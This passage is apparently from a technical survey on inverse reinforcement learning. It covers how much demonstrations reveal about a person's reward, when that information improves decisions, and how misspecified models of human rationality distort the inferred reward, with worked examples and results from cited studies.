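A feature the person ignores looks like one the person doesn't value. The method finds features that vary widely across demonstrations and requests new demonstrations in which the person attends to them. It then gives those features a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones.

Twelve people gave a real robot arm extra demonstrations without guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, or after the robot named the feature it was unsure about. The robot always named the right feature in this study. On a normalized scale, the quality of the learned reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot's attempt.

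Much of this gain came from the weighting. When Merker and colleagues weighted all the demonstrations equally, the change after naming the feature was −0.017, no better than in the other conditions. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Applying it in all three would not be sensible in practice, since a robot that has not named the feature has no reason to think that people attended to it. But given these results, the study does not clearly show that the new demonstrations were better in themselves.

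People did not find teaching with this guidance significantly less work, and only five of the twelve preferred it. Another five preferred to watch the robot's attempt first, some because it gave them a concrete path to correct. But the guidance did change how people demonstrated. Most said they had emphasized the feature the robot named, while those who watched its attempt often misidentified the problem. Guided demonstrations also varied more on the features the robot had not named. People seem to have taught one part of the reward by taking less care over the others, and so probably revealed less about those.

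## Does more information about the reward lead to better decisions?

In the paperclip game, the demonstrator that revealed the most about θ produced the lowest joint return. Bits measure how much the observer's uncertainty falls, but an observer who has to act benefits only from information that can change its choice.

How much a policy or a trajectory is worth therefore depends on the decision. If the observer sees evidence x and then picks an action a that earns u(a, θ), the most it can expect to earn is

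Σ_x P(x) max_a Σ_θ P(θ | x) u(a, θ)

The evidence is worth the difference between this and what the observer would earn by choosing from its prior alone.

Suppose an observer in the one-cell grid considers four equally likely pairs of rewards: (2, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 4). Ann always steps to the better cell. Bob steps up if the larger reward is 4 and down if it is 2, wherever that reward is. Each policy splits the four pairs into two groups of two, so each carries exactly 1 bit. The observer might then face either of two decisions:

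| Decision | No evidence | After watching Ann | After watching Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one cell and collect its reward | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Pay 3 points to collect both rewards, or do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Ann shows where the reward is, and Bob shows how large it is. If the reward could have eight sizes and Bob used a different policy for each, he would reveal 3 bits, but those bits would not help an observer who has to pick a cell.

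Evidence that carries few bits about the reward can't be worth much. If an action's reward can vary by at most B, evidence that carries I nats can raise the expected reward by at most B√(I/2). This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far the evidence can move the observer's beliefs from its prior. Evidence that carries 0.01 bits (about 0.007 nats) is therefore worth at most 6% of B. Evidence that carries many bits may still be worth little.

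### Differences that never change the best policy

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the best policy, and neither does the disguise γh(s′) − h(s).

Skalse and colleagues consider a person who can compare any two lotteries over trajectories, such as a coin toss between a good trajectory and a bad one. They prove that even a complete record of these preferences leaves the scale of the reward undetermined, along with any disguise in which h is the same at every starting state. The preferences are still enough for an observer to maximize expected return in that environment. The observer needs the scale only if it has to weigh the reward against something else, such as a price.

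The disguise stays harmless in a new environment if the observer records the reward as a function of the state, action and next state, and the discount factor stays the same. It can do harm if the observer records only an average reward for each state and action, because this average depends on the old transition probabilities.

For example, suppose action 1 gives 1 point and leads to x, while action 2 gives 2 points and leads to y. Both x and y give 0 points and end the run. With γ = 0.9, a disguise with h(x) = 10 and h = 0 everywhere else raises the recorded reward for action 1 from 1 to 10 and lowers the reward in x from 0 to −10. In the old environment these changes cancel, and action 1 is still worth 10 − 9 = 1. If a new environment swaps the destinations, the observer calculates that action 1 is worth 10 and action 2 is worth 2 − 9 = −7, so it chooses action 1, although action 2 still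 gives more points.

A difference in rewards that did not matter before can also start to matter when the transition probabilities change, as in Chan and colleagues' construction, where the observer must act in |Θ| new environments.

### Which evidence is better for every decision?

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every possible decision. A source Y is a *garbled* version of X if someone who sees X, but does not know θ, could produce Y by adding noise:

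P(y | θ) = Σ_x K(y | x) P(x | θ)

where the noise K does not depend on θ. Blackwell proved that X is at least as good as Y for every prior and every u exactly when Y is a garbled version of X. One direction is easy to see. An observer who has X can add the noise itself and then do whatever it would have done with Y. The converse is harder to prove: if no such K exists, there is some decision for which Y is better.

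In the one-cell grid with rewards (2, 1) and (1, 2), a step by a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 is a garbled version of a rational step, because you can simulate it by reversing a rational step with probability 0.27. One rational step is therefore at least as useful as one Boltzmann-rational step for any decision about these two rewards.

With all 25 pairs, neither kind of step is a garbled version of the other, because the probability of a Boltzmann-rational mistake now depends on the rewards. Suppose the observer knows that the pair is (1, 0) or (4, 0), with equal probability, and must decide whether to give up 2 points to collect the reward in the upper cell. A rational demonstrator steps up in both cases, so the observer learns nothing and does best to collect the reward, gaining 0.5 points on average. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is much more likely to step down under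 (1, 0), so the observer can decline after a step down, which raises its average gain to 0.62 points.

Mutual information never contradicts Blackwell's ordering, because by the data-processing inequality a garbled source cannot carry more bits than the original. It equals the value of a source for one particular decision, in which the observer reports probabilities and is scored by log loss. But mutual information also ranks pairs of sources that Blackwell's ordering does not rank. It would rank the 3 bits about the size of a reward above the 1 bit about its location, even for an observer who has to pick a cell.

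Skalse and colleagues similarly define one source as no more ambiguous than another if each of its groups of indistinguishable rewards fits inside one of the other's groups. For complete policies, this gives the same order as Blackwell's, because when θ fully determines Y, an observer can produce Y from X only if X shows which of Y's groups θ belongs to.

The same test applies to the task the observer wants to carry out. A task *tolerates* the ambiguity of a source if rewards that the source cannot distinguish always lead to the same result. Finding an optimal policy in the original environment tolerates the ambiguity of almost every source studied. In the grid with 25 pairs, a Boltzmann-rational policy carries about twice as many bits as a rational policy that breaks ties between cells uniformly at random, but an observer acting in the same grid can earn the highest possible return after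 learning either policy.

Error-free rankings of trajectories are the exception. Suppose a person ranks trajectory A above B and B above C, and the observer must choose between a certain B and an even chance of A or C. If the returns are 10, 4 and 0, the gamble is better because it is worth 5 on average. If they are 10, 6 and 0, B is better. The ranking is the same in both cases, so it does not determine the best policy when outcomes are uncertain.

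### The set of rewards that remain

Some researchers measure what a demonstrator reveals by the *feasible reward set*, which contains all the rewards that fit its behaviour. This needs no prior. If the demonstrator is optimal, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* writes every reward in the set as

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − ζ(s, a)

The terms in V are the usual potential shaping, averaged over the next state. The last term, ζ(s, a), is the return that the demonstrator would lose by taking action a once in state s. It is zero for actions that the demonstrator takes, and for other actions it can be any positive number that the range of possible rewards allows.

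An imperfect demonstrator helps by limiting ζ from above. Suppose the observer knows that this demonstrator loses at most ε compared with the optimal one, whatever the starting state. Then

Σ_s n(s) Σ_a π(a | s) ζ(s, a) ≤ ε

where π is the imperfect policy and n(s) is its expected discounted number of visits to s. The actions it takes cannot be much worse than the best ones, or it would lose more than ε.

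In a single decision between two actions, the rewards r₁ and r₂ are unknown but lie between 0 and 1. The optimal demonstrator takes action 1, which shows that r₁ ≥ r₂. An imperfect demonstrator takes action 2 and is known to lose at most 0.2, so r₁ − r₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. This rules out 64% of the remaining reward pairs, which provides 1.5 bits of information if the observer considered them all equally likely. If the imperfect demonstrator took action 2 only a tenth of the time, the same limit on its average loss would allow differences of up to 2 and so rule out nothing. A demonstrator that behaves exactly like the optimal one also rules out no further pairs.

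The extra information that imperfect demonstrators give about the reward doesn't help the observer act in the same environment, because the observer can copy the optimal demonstrator there. This information becomes useful if the environment changes. Getting it also takes more data, because the observer must estimate the imperfect policies too. The paper proves a lower bound on the number of samples needed, and this bound grows as the imperfect demonstrators' actions become rarer.

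Without an optimal demonstrator to copy, a smaller set can lead to better decisions in the same environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* keeps a reward r if, for every demonstrator k,

(highest return possible under r) − (return of demonstrator k under r) ≤ ε_k

The observer can check this by linear programming. The paper measures the remaining uncertainty as the most return that the policy optimal under the true reward could lose under any reward still in the set. Two theorems bound this loss. It is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the limits ε_k are small. It can also be small even if every demonstrator is far from optimal, provided that each seriously wrong reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator's limit.

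The paper tests this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew what to do at only one portal and ignored the rest. The truly optimal policy fell short by 0.389 under the reward inferred from one demonstrator, and by 0.043 under the reward inferred from all 20. A maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to all the data, barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550.

A constant reward gets a perfect score of zero on this measure, although it gives the observer no basis for choosing between actions. The method rules out constant rewards by comparing with a poor baseline policy, but the score does not measure how much return an observer would earn by planning with the inferred reward.

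A second experiment is more convincing on this point. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. A small language model learned to score answers from their demonstrations. It scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Giving every answer the same score would have achieved 50%. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, because it learned to favour the mistakes that most demonstrators made.

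In both papers, part of the information comes from the limits on the demonstrators' losses, not from their behaviour. An observer who does not know these limits cannot draw the same conclusions.

### Measuring information about regret

An observer whose main goal is to act well can measure information about its own possible mistakes instead of information about θ. Bajgar and colleagues show why with a two-state example. In one state, action 1 gives a reward of 5 or 7 with equal probability, and action 2 gives a reward of 1. In the other, each action independently gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1.

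In an older method, by Lopes and colleagues, the observer requests a demonstration in the state where it is most uncertain about a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's policy. This uncertainty is 1 bit in the first state and 0.86 bits in the second, so the observer requests a demonstration in the first. But it already knows that action 1 is best there, so learning the policy would not raise its expected reward. Learning the policy in the second state would raise it from 2.90 to 2.99.

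Part of the problem is that the method counts the bits in the policy rather than in the next action. If the choices affect only the immediate reward and β = 2, a single action carries about 0.00015 bits in the first state and 0.085 bits in the second. Counting the bits in the next action would therefore be enough for an observer to choose the right state.

Bajgar and colleagues' method, PAC-EIG, goes further. For each state and each alternative action, it asks whether the observer's planned action is at least as good as the alternative, worse by less than ε(1 − γ), or worse by at least that much. If E is the full list of answers, the observer asks for a demonstration from the starting state that maximizes

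I(ξ; E)

instead of I(ξ; θ). The threshold contains 1 − γ because a loss below ε(1 − γ) at every step adds up to less than ε in total. Since θ determines E, I(ξ; E) can never exceed I(ξ; θ). The rest of I(ξ; θ) is about differences that do not affect the answers.

The method stops when the observer has a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Until then, Bajgar and colleagues prove, there is always a state where one demonstrated action provides at least

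δ (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / ( 4 |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S| )

nats about E. Because the observer's initial uncertainty is finite, it must eventually reach the goal. The guarantee is very loose, however. With 100 states, five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it allows about nine trillion demonstrations.

In practice, far fewer were enough. On random ten-by-ten grids with only two possible starting states, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the observer expects to visit reached zero regret by the 50th demonstrated action. Choosing demonstrations by information about the reward left more regret. Without the weights, PAC-EIG did about as well as the reward-based method, so the improvement came from giving less weight to states the observer would rarely enter. On eight-by-eight grids where the observer could start anywhere, both measures led to similar regret and uncertainty about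 the reward. More information about the reward did lead to better decisions there, probably because almost every state mattered.

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to an observer that asks people for ratings or comparisons instead of demonstrations. The observer first finds the two plausible policies, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in return G is most uncertain. It then asks the question q that maximizes

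I( G(π₁) − G(π₂) ; answer to q )

In the paper's example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. It has time for only four moves, which leaves two routes that could be best. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only has to ask about the apple and the corn. Learning the whole reward would require asking about all four foods.

Lindner and colleagues then simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings, the regret was:

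| How the observer chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Information about differences in return | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |

Choosing questions to gain the most information about the reward was no better than choosing them at random. The paper's method led to much better policies, although its estimate of the reward was not necessarily more accurate overall. Its advantage was small in a simple driving task, and in a few larger simulations with a neural network, it did worse than asking random questions.

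Information about regret is useful only for the decisions the observer had in mind. Lindner and colleagues warn that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward for use in other environments. If the cherry were on only one of the routes in a new maze, the robot would need to know the cherry's value, which it had not asked about. An observer that does not know which decisions it will face has a better reason to maximize information about θ.

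### Watching in a second environment

I(θ; d(θ)) depends on both the demonstrator and the environment, so observing the same demonstrator in a different environment can reveal things about the reward that no amount of further observation in the original environment would.

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 takes action 1, which leads to x, 73% of the time. Otherwise it takes action 2, which leads to y. We can infer from its choices that action 1 is better by ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 point, but not whether the demonstrator prefers the action itself or reaching x. In a second environment with the destinations swapped, it takes action 1 only 55% of the time, an advantage of 0.2 points. If x and y are worth the same in both environments, the action itself accounts for 0.6 points of the original advantage and reaching x rather than y accounts for the other 0.4.

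Cao and colleagues use the same idea in their proof for entropy-regularized demonstrators, whose policies are Boltzmann-rational with action values that include a bonus for varied behaviour. In one environment, the rewards that fit a policy π are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v can be any function of the state. The policy determines the first term but says nothing about v, so one number per state stays unknown. A second environment gives another expression for the same reward, with its own policy, transition probabilities, discount factor and unknown v. Setting the two equal gives |S| × |A| linear equations for 2|S| unknowns. With ten states and five actions, there are 50 equations for 20 unknowns. If the environments are different enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant.

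*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when this fails. The observer cannot tell a false reward from the true one if the true reward can be transformed into it in both environments without changing the demonstrator's behavior, even if the two transformations differ. This happens, for example, when the environments are identical.

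Environments that differ only slightly are also a problem. The equations have a unique solution in theory, but small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. Rational demonstrators reveal less here than entropy-regularized ones. Cao and colleagues note that watching rational demonstrators in suitably chosen environments determines a state-only reward up to scale and a constant.

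### Curvature and the choice of environment

To choose between environments, an observer needs to know how much each one would reveal about different parts of the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure this by curvature. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ, and that the demonstrator is entropy-regularized with a known β. If V_P(θ) is the highest value such a demonstrator can reach in environment P, counting the bonus for varied behaviour, the information that P provides is the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian:

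H_P(θ) = ∇²V_P(θ)

The first derivatives of V_P are the features the demonstrator can expect to collect, so the second derivatives measure how strongly its behaviour responds to changes in the reward.

In the one-cell grid with a single step, V is (1/β) log(e^(βθ₁) + e^(βθ₂)). If p is the probability of a step up, the curvature in the direction (x, y) is

β p(1 − p) (x − y)²

If both rewards rise equally, x = y and the curvature is zero, so the observer cannot detect the change from any amount of data. In other directions, more curvature means the observer needs fewer demonstrations.

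Multiplying this curvature by β gives the Fisher information in one step of the demonstration. When the rewards differ by 1 point, the Fisher information about the difference is 0.20 at β = 1, 0.42 at β = 2, 0.17 at β = 5 and 0.005 at β = 10. Unlike the mutual information with the policy, both the curvature and the information in a short trajectory reflect how hard it is to tell similar policies apart.

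Curvature also measures how much an error in θ matters. If the observer's estimate is wrong by u, its regret in environment P is approximately

½ uᵀ H_P(θ) u

The parts of the reward that behaviour in P cannot reveal are therefore the parts that the observer doesn't need in P. This match depends on how Villin and colleagues define regret. Their observer receives the same bonus for varied behaviour as the demonstrator, so it benefits from knowing how much better one action is than another, whereas an observer that takes the best action only needs to know which action that is.

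The match also holds only within one environment. An observer that will act in several environments should watch the demonstrator in those where a remaining error could lead to poor decisions. Villin and colleagues' method does this by comparing each environment's Hessian with the sum of the Hessians from the demonstrations so far. It first cycles through all the available environments until its estimate of θ is reliable, then always chooses the one where a demonstration would add the most information.

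They prove that the worst regret across the available environments then falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. Regret falls faster than the error in θ, which shrinks as 1/√n, because regret depends on the square of that error. The number of available environments affects the length of the first phase but not the rate. In an environment outside the available set, some regret may remain however large n is, because the observer may need to know a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

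Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes with three goals each. An observer that actively chose its mazes from the start had as little regret after 20 trajectories as one that took the mazes in turn had after 100. The active observer skipped the method's first phase, which the proof of its guarantee requires. The version that includes this phase caught up after about 60 trajectories.

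The benefit of actively choosing environments depends on how much they differ. In another experiment, Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten random environments. Active choice helped most when the environments differed unevenly, and had no advantage when all ten revealed the same things about the reward. After 100 trajectories from an unevenly differing set, the worst regret over 1,000 new environments was 0.126 for active choice from the start, 0.196 for taking the environments in turn and 0.244 for watching the demonstrator in only one.

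In the maze experiment, the method often chose mazes where walls kept the demonstrator from reaching any goal. If the rest of the maze is open, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows the observer that all the squares it can reach are worth the same.

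## What happens when the observer has the wrong model of the demonstrator?

In the simulations where biased demonstrators revealed more about the reward than rational ones, the observer knew the bias and its exact strength, but nobody knows this about a real person. An observer that assumes the wrong planner can misread behaviour so badly that it would have done better without observing any.

### The cost in bits

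Let P(θ | ξ) be the posterior that follows from the demonstrator's true planner, and Q(θ | ξ) the one that the observer computes from a wrong planner. As with an approximate posterior, the observer's expected log loss is

H(θ | ξ) + E[ D(P ‖ Q) ]

The observer's expected loss is the loss under the correct model plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior P to the observer's posterior Q. This divergence has no upper limit. Watching the demonstrator therefore lowers the loss by I(θ; ξ) − E[D(P ‖ Q)]. If the average divergence is larger than the mutual information I(θ; ξ), the observer ends up worse off than with its prior.

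Suppose two rewards are equally likely and the demonstrator's behaviour is unrelated to either. An observer that knows this keeps each reward at probability one half, for a log loss of 1 bit. Another observer believes that the behaviour points to the true reward 90% of the time, so it assigns 90% probability to whichever reward the behaviour points to. It is right half the time, with a loss of 0.15 bits, and wrong half the time, with a loss of 3.32 bits, so its average loss is 1.74 bits.

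More data can increase the loss from a wrong model. In the one-cell grid with rewards (2, 1) and (1, 2), suppose the demonstrator chooses each action by tossing a coin, while the observer assumes β = 1. Each step multiplies or divides the observer's odds by e, so the odds drift randomly away from even. After 100 steps, the expected loss is about 5.9 bits.

The loss is limited if the assumed behaviour is close to the real behaviour. By the chain rule for divergences, E[D(P ‖ Q)] is at most the divergence between the true and assumed distributions of trajectories, averaged over the prior. If the two models differ by 0.01 bits per action on average, a thirty-step trajectory can add at most 0.3 bits to the loss.

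### Treating a biased demonstrator as noisily rational

Chan and colleagues measured how much the most common wrong assumption increases the observer's loss. They simulated biased demonstrators in their random problems and in the driving task, and had the observer treat every one as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The observer's loss was sometimes higher than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. Using the wrong model also made a much larger difference to the loss than which bias the demonstrator had when the observer modeled that bias correctly.

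The high β explains part of this. At β = 10, the observer assumes an action worth 1 point less than the best one is about 22,000 times less likely. A biased demonstrator may take such actions routinely, and each one can count as up to 14 bits of evidence against the true reward.

In one gridworld example, a myopic demonstrator plans at most four steps ahead. It heads for the lower of two rewards on the grid because the upper one is more than four steps away. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would take that path only if the lower reward was not much smaller than the upper one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore concludes that the two rewards are similar in size, even though the demonstrator's path depended only on distance.

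When the near cell on the left of the corridor from the earlier simulations is worth 1 and the far cell on the right is worth either 1 or 4, the myopic demonstrator always goes left, so the loss of an observer with the correct model stays at 1 bit. After one trip to the left, an observer that assumes β = 10 and optimal action values puts the odds at 300 to 1 in favor of the far cell being worth 1. Its expected loss is then 4.1 bits and rises with every further trip.

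The same wrong model can also help the observer. Suppose instead that the far cell is known to be worth 4, the near cell is worth 0 or 1, and the demonstrator goes right when it sees no reward nearby. If the demonstrator goes left, the observer becomes almost certain that the near cell is worth 1, which is correct. The observer learns very little if the demonstrator goes right, so its expected loss is about 0.5 bits.

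Chan and colleagues also tested smaller errors. In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. So did an observer that confused the two forms of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon. These results are encouraging, but the Boltzmann model is a weak baseline because using it could be worse than no inference at all. Chan and colleagues say that actually benefiting from irrationality "still requires precise models".

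### Why it is safer to underestimate β

Many researchers keep the Boltzmann model and simply set β to 1 or another fixed value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that setting it too high does much more harm than setting it too low. The one-cell grid with rewards (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows the same asymmetry. If the true β is 1, the observer's expected loss after one step is:

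| β the observer assumes | Expected log loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 3.88 |

An observer that assumes too low a β here learns less than it could, but never does worse than the prior. One that assumes too high a β treats mistakes as preferences. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person's choice falls short of the best option by Δ, an observer that assumes β gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βΔ) under the true reward.

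They also argue that underestimating β does no harm when the demonstrator is optimal, because the true reward then remains a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed β. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim is not true in general. If the true reward is (2, 1) and the demonstrator steps up, the reward (4, 0) makes that step more probable than the true reward does at every β above zero.

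Ghosal and colleagues recommend measuring β. They give a person a known reward function, ask for feedback on it, and choose the β that makes this feedback most probable. In simulated gridworlds with noisy demonstrators, four calibration rewards with five pieces of feedback each were enough for the estimated β to work about as well as the true one.

They then simulated people with a systematic bias as well as noise. Fitting β instead of using the default of 1 reduced regret for myopia and for extremal bias (caring about the best moment instead of the total), though regret often remained much higher than with the correct model. Fitting β did not help with optimism. The best-fitting β for an optimistic demonstrator varies from one reward to another, so a value measured on one task does not carry over to the next. With a severely myopic demonstrator (discount factor 0.1), the Boltzmann model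 matched the behaviour closely, but so many rewards explained it equally well that the observer could not find the true one.

The person's β also affects which kind of feedback is worth asking for. A demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories, and a comparison is a choice between two. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations carry more information when β is high and comparisons carry more when it is low. Suppose a person can choose among 100 options, one of which is worth 1 point and the other 99 worth 0. The observer knows only that the valuable option is one of a certain four. At β = 10, a free choice among all 100 carries 1.99 bits, and a comparison between two of the four carries 0.50. At β = 1, the comparison carries 0.08 bits and the free choice only 0.01, because the person usually picks one of the other 96 options, which gives the observer no information about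 which of the four is valuable.

An observer that misjudges β can therefore ask the wrong questions as well as misread the answers. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with seven people, who gave demonstrations through a deliberately difficult interface and answered comparisons. Fitting β improved the reward inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the observer chose which kind of feedback to request. The sample is small, and the method needs people who can pursue a reward assigned by a researcher.

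### Behaviour alone cannot separate the planner from the reward

An observer cannot infer both the planner and the reward from behaviour without further assumptions, although that would be better than assuming a planner. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this. For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R, namely the one that returns π whatever the reward is. Even complete knowledge of the policy therefore rules out no reward function.

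An observer in this position cannot protect itself by choosing a cautious policy. Suppose the best possible return under some reward R is V⁺, the worst is V⁻, and the observer's policy earns v. Its regret is V⁺ − v if the true reward is R, and v − V⁻ if the true reward is −R. These two regrets add up to V⁺ − V⁻, which is the largest possible regret, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

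Results of this kind usually disappear once simpler explanations get a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. They point out three very simple explanations of any deterministic policy π:

- The demonstrator has a reward of zero everywhere and follows π out of habit.
- It gets 1 point for each action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
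- It loses 1 point for each action that π prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program for any other explanation must already contain enough to compute π, and turning it into one of these three takes only a few more instructions, so none of the three can be much longer than the shortest explanation. A realistic explanation is probably much longer because it has to specify every bias and its size, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. Their example is anchoring, where irrelevant numbers change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic explanation is a single character.

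Seeing the demonstrator in more environments rules out some of these explanations, but not all. If a planner d and a reward R explain the behaviour, then so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then applies d. The two explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment and have almost the same description length. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two theories that always make the same predictions keep the same relative probability whatever the data. This is harmless for a physicist, who can use either theory, but an observer that wants to help the demonstrator would maximise R under one explanation and minimise it under the other.

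An observer with a strong prior about which explanation is right has little uncertainty left. An observer that considers the two explanations equally likely always has 1 bit of uncertainty about the reward, but one that thinks people are a thousand times more likely to pursue what they want than to avoid it has only 0.01 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions*. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong.

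### Learning the planner with some help

Shah and colleagues tried two such assumptions. In the method described earlier, the observer learns the planner from tasks with known rewards. In a second method it knows no rewards, but it starts from a neural network trained to plan optimally and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. They compared both with observers that assumed a fixed planner, on six types of demonstrator with and without Boltzmann noise. The scores below are again average returns as a percentage of the maximum:

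| Observer's planner | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned, starting from optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Assumed optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assumed optimal, exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. But the method in the last row, which replaces the neural network with nearly exact planning, beat the learned planners for all six noise-free demonstrators, even though its model was wrong for five of them. The network's planning errors hurt performance more for these demonstrators than the wrong model did. With noisy demonstrators, the learned planners did better than the nearly exact planner, which assumed an optimal demonstrator and scored only 8.7% when the demonstrator was merely Boltzmann-rational.

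Removing the optimal starting point, and with it the normative assumption, reduced the average score from 86.4% to 2.6%. Yet this version predicted the demonstrators' actions in rearranged grids better than any of the others. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% with the starting point. It had found a planner and a reward that reproduced the behaviour together, but the reward was useless on its own.

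Schwarzer and colleagues train their planner-free network on pairs of behaviours and known rewards, and prove that, with enough data, its output approaches the mean of the true posterior over rewards. An observer that maximizes this mean reward achieves the highest expected return given what it saw. The proof assumes a sufficiently flexible network and training examples drawn from the same distribution as the behaviour the observer later interprets.

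Their method can interpret behaviour that does not attempt the task. In one experiment, a simulated arm only gestured towards where it wanted an object, and the observer had to move the object there. On a scale where 1 means the object is at the goal throughout, the observer scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for an agent trained on the true reward. Three imitation methods scored about zero.

The main drawback is the amount of labelled data required. When the arm drew a circle around a wrong position and the observer had to reach the right one, the score rose from 0.50 with 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states per task to 0.93 with 1,280 tasks and 10,000 states per task. Learning to move an object from such demonstrations took far more data, and 80 tasks with 100 states per task gave a score of only 0.02. With human demonstrators, someone must also supply the rewards. If researchers assign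 them, people may behave differently from how they do when pursuing their own goals, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The robot in the study by Merker and colleagues gets a lighter form of help by asking people to attend to a particular feature. Behaviour depends only on the product of a feature's β and its weight, so it can't show whether a person overlooked the feature or doesn't care about it. This is a small version of the planner–reward problem. Because the robot made the request, it can assume different β values for the old and new demonstrations, which it could not have inferred from the demonstrations alone.

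### How accurate does the model have to be?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for each standard planner under which the inferred reward is still good enough despite errors in the observer's model. As Schwarzer and colleagues summarize the condition for the Boltzmann model, an observer with unlimited data gets the right optimal policies if and only if the demonstrator takes optimal actions most often. The exact pattern of mistakes does not matter. A careless demonstrator meets this condition, but the myopic one in the corridor does not, because its usual action is wrong.

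In their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that even a very mild error in the model of the demonstrator can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

A choice between an immediate and a delayed reward shows how this can happen. Action 1 gives 900 points now, and action 2 gives either 980 or 999 points one step later. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.91. If the delayed reward is 999, the demonstrator values it at 899.1 and takes action 1 in 71% of cases. The observer thinks the demonstrator would value 999 delayed points at 909.1 and almost never take action 1. Seeing action 1 once therefore multiplies the observer's odds in favour of 980 by almost 9,000.

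*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one hopeful one, both for an observer that picks the single most probable reward. The discouraging result applies whenever actions are continuous. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose policy is as close to the model as you like, in every state and under every reward, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the demonstrator's policy only at the exact actions in the dataset. These narrow changes barely affect the divergence between the policies, but they completely change which reward makes the data most probable. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and real biases have no reason to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

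Their hopeful result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of θ, with curvature of at least c. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Then

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[ D(π ‖ π̂) ]

where θ̂ is the inferred reward parameter, θ* is the true one, and the divergence is between the demonstrator's policy and the assumed one, both under the true reward. Because the left side is a squared error, halving the bound on the error itself takes a model with a quarter of the divergence.

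The constant c can be very small. In the two-action example with θ between 1 and 2, c is 0.105 at β = 1 and 0.0011 at β = 5, so the factor 2/c rises from 19 to about 1,800. The bound is therefore weakest for nearly rational demonstrators. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for a demonstrator with the wrong discount factor, but that bound is loose too. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.90, it is 720 nats.

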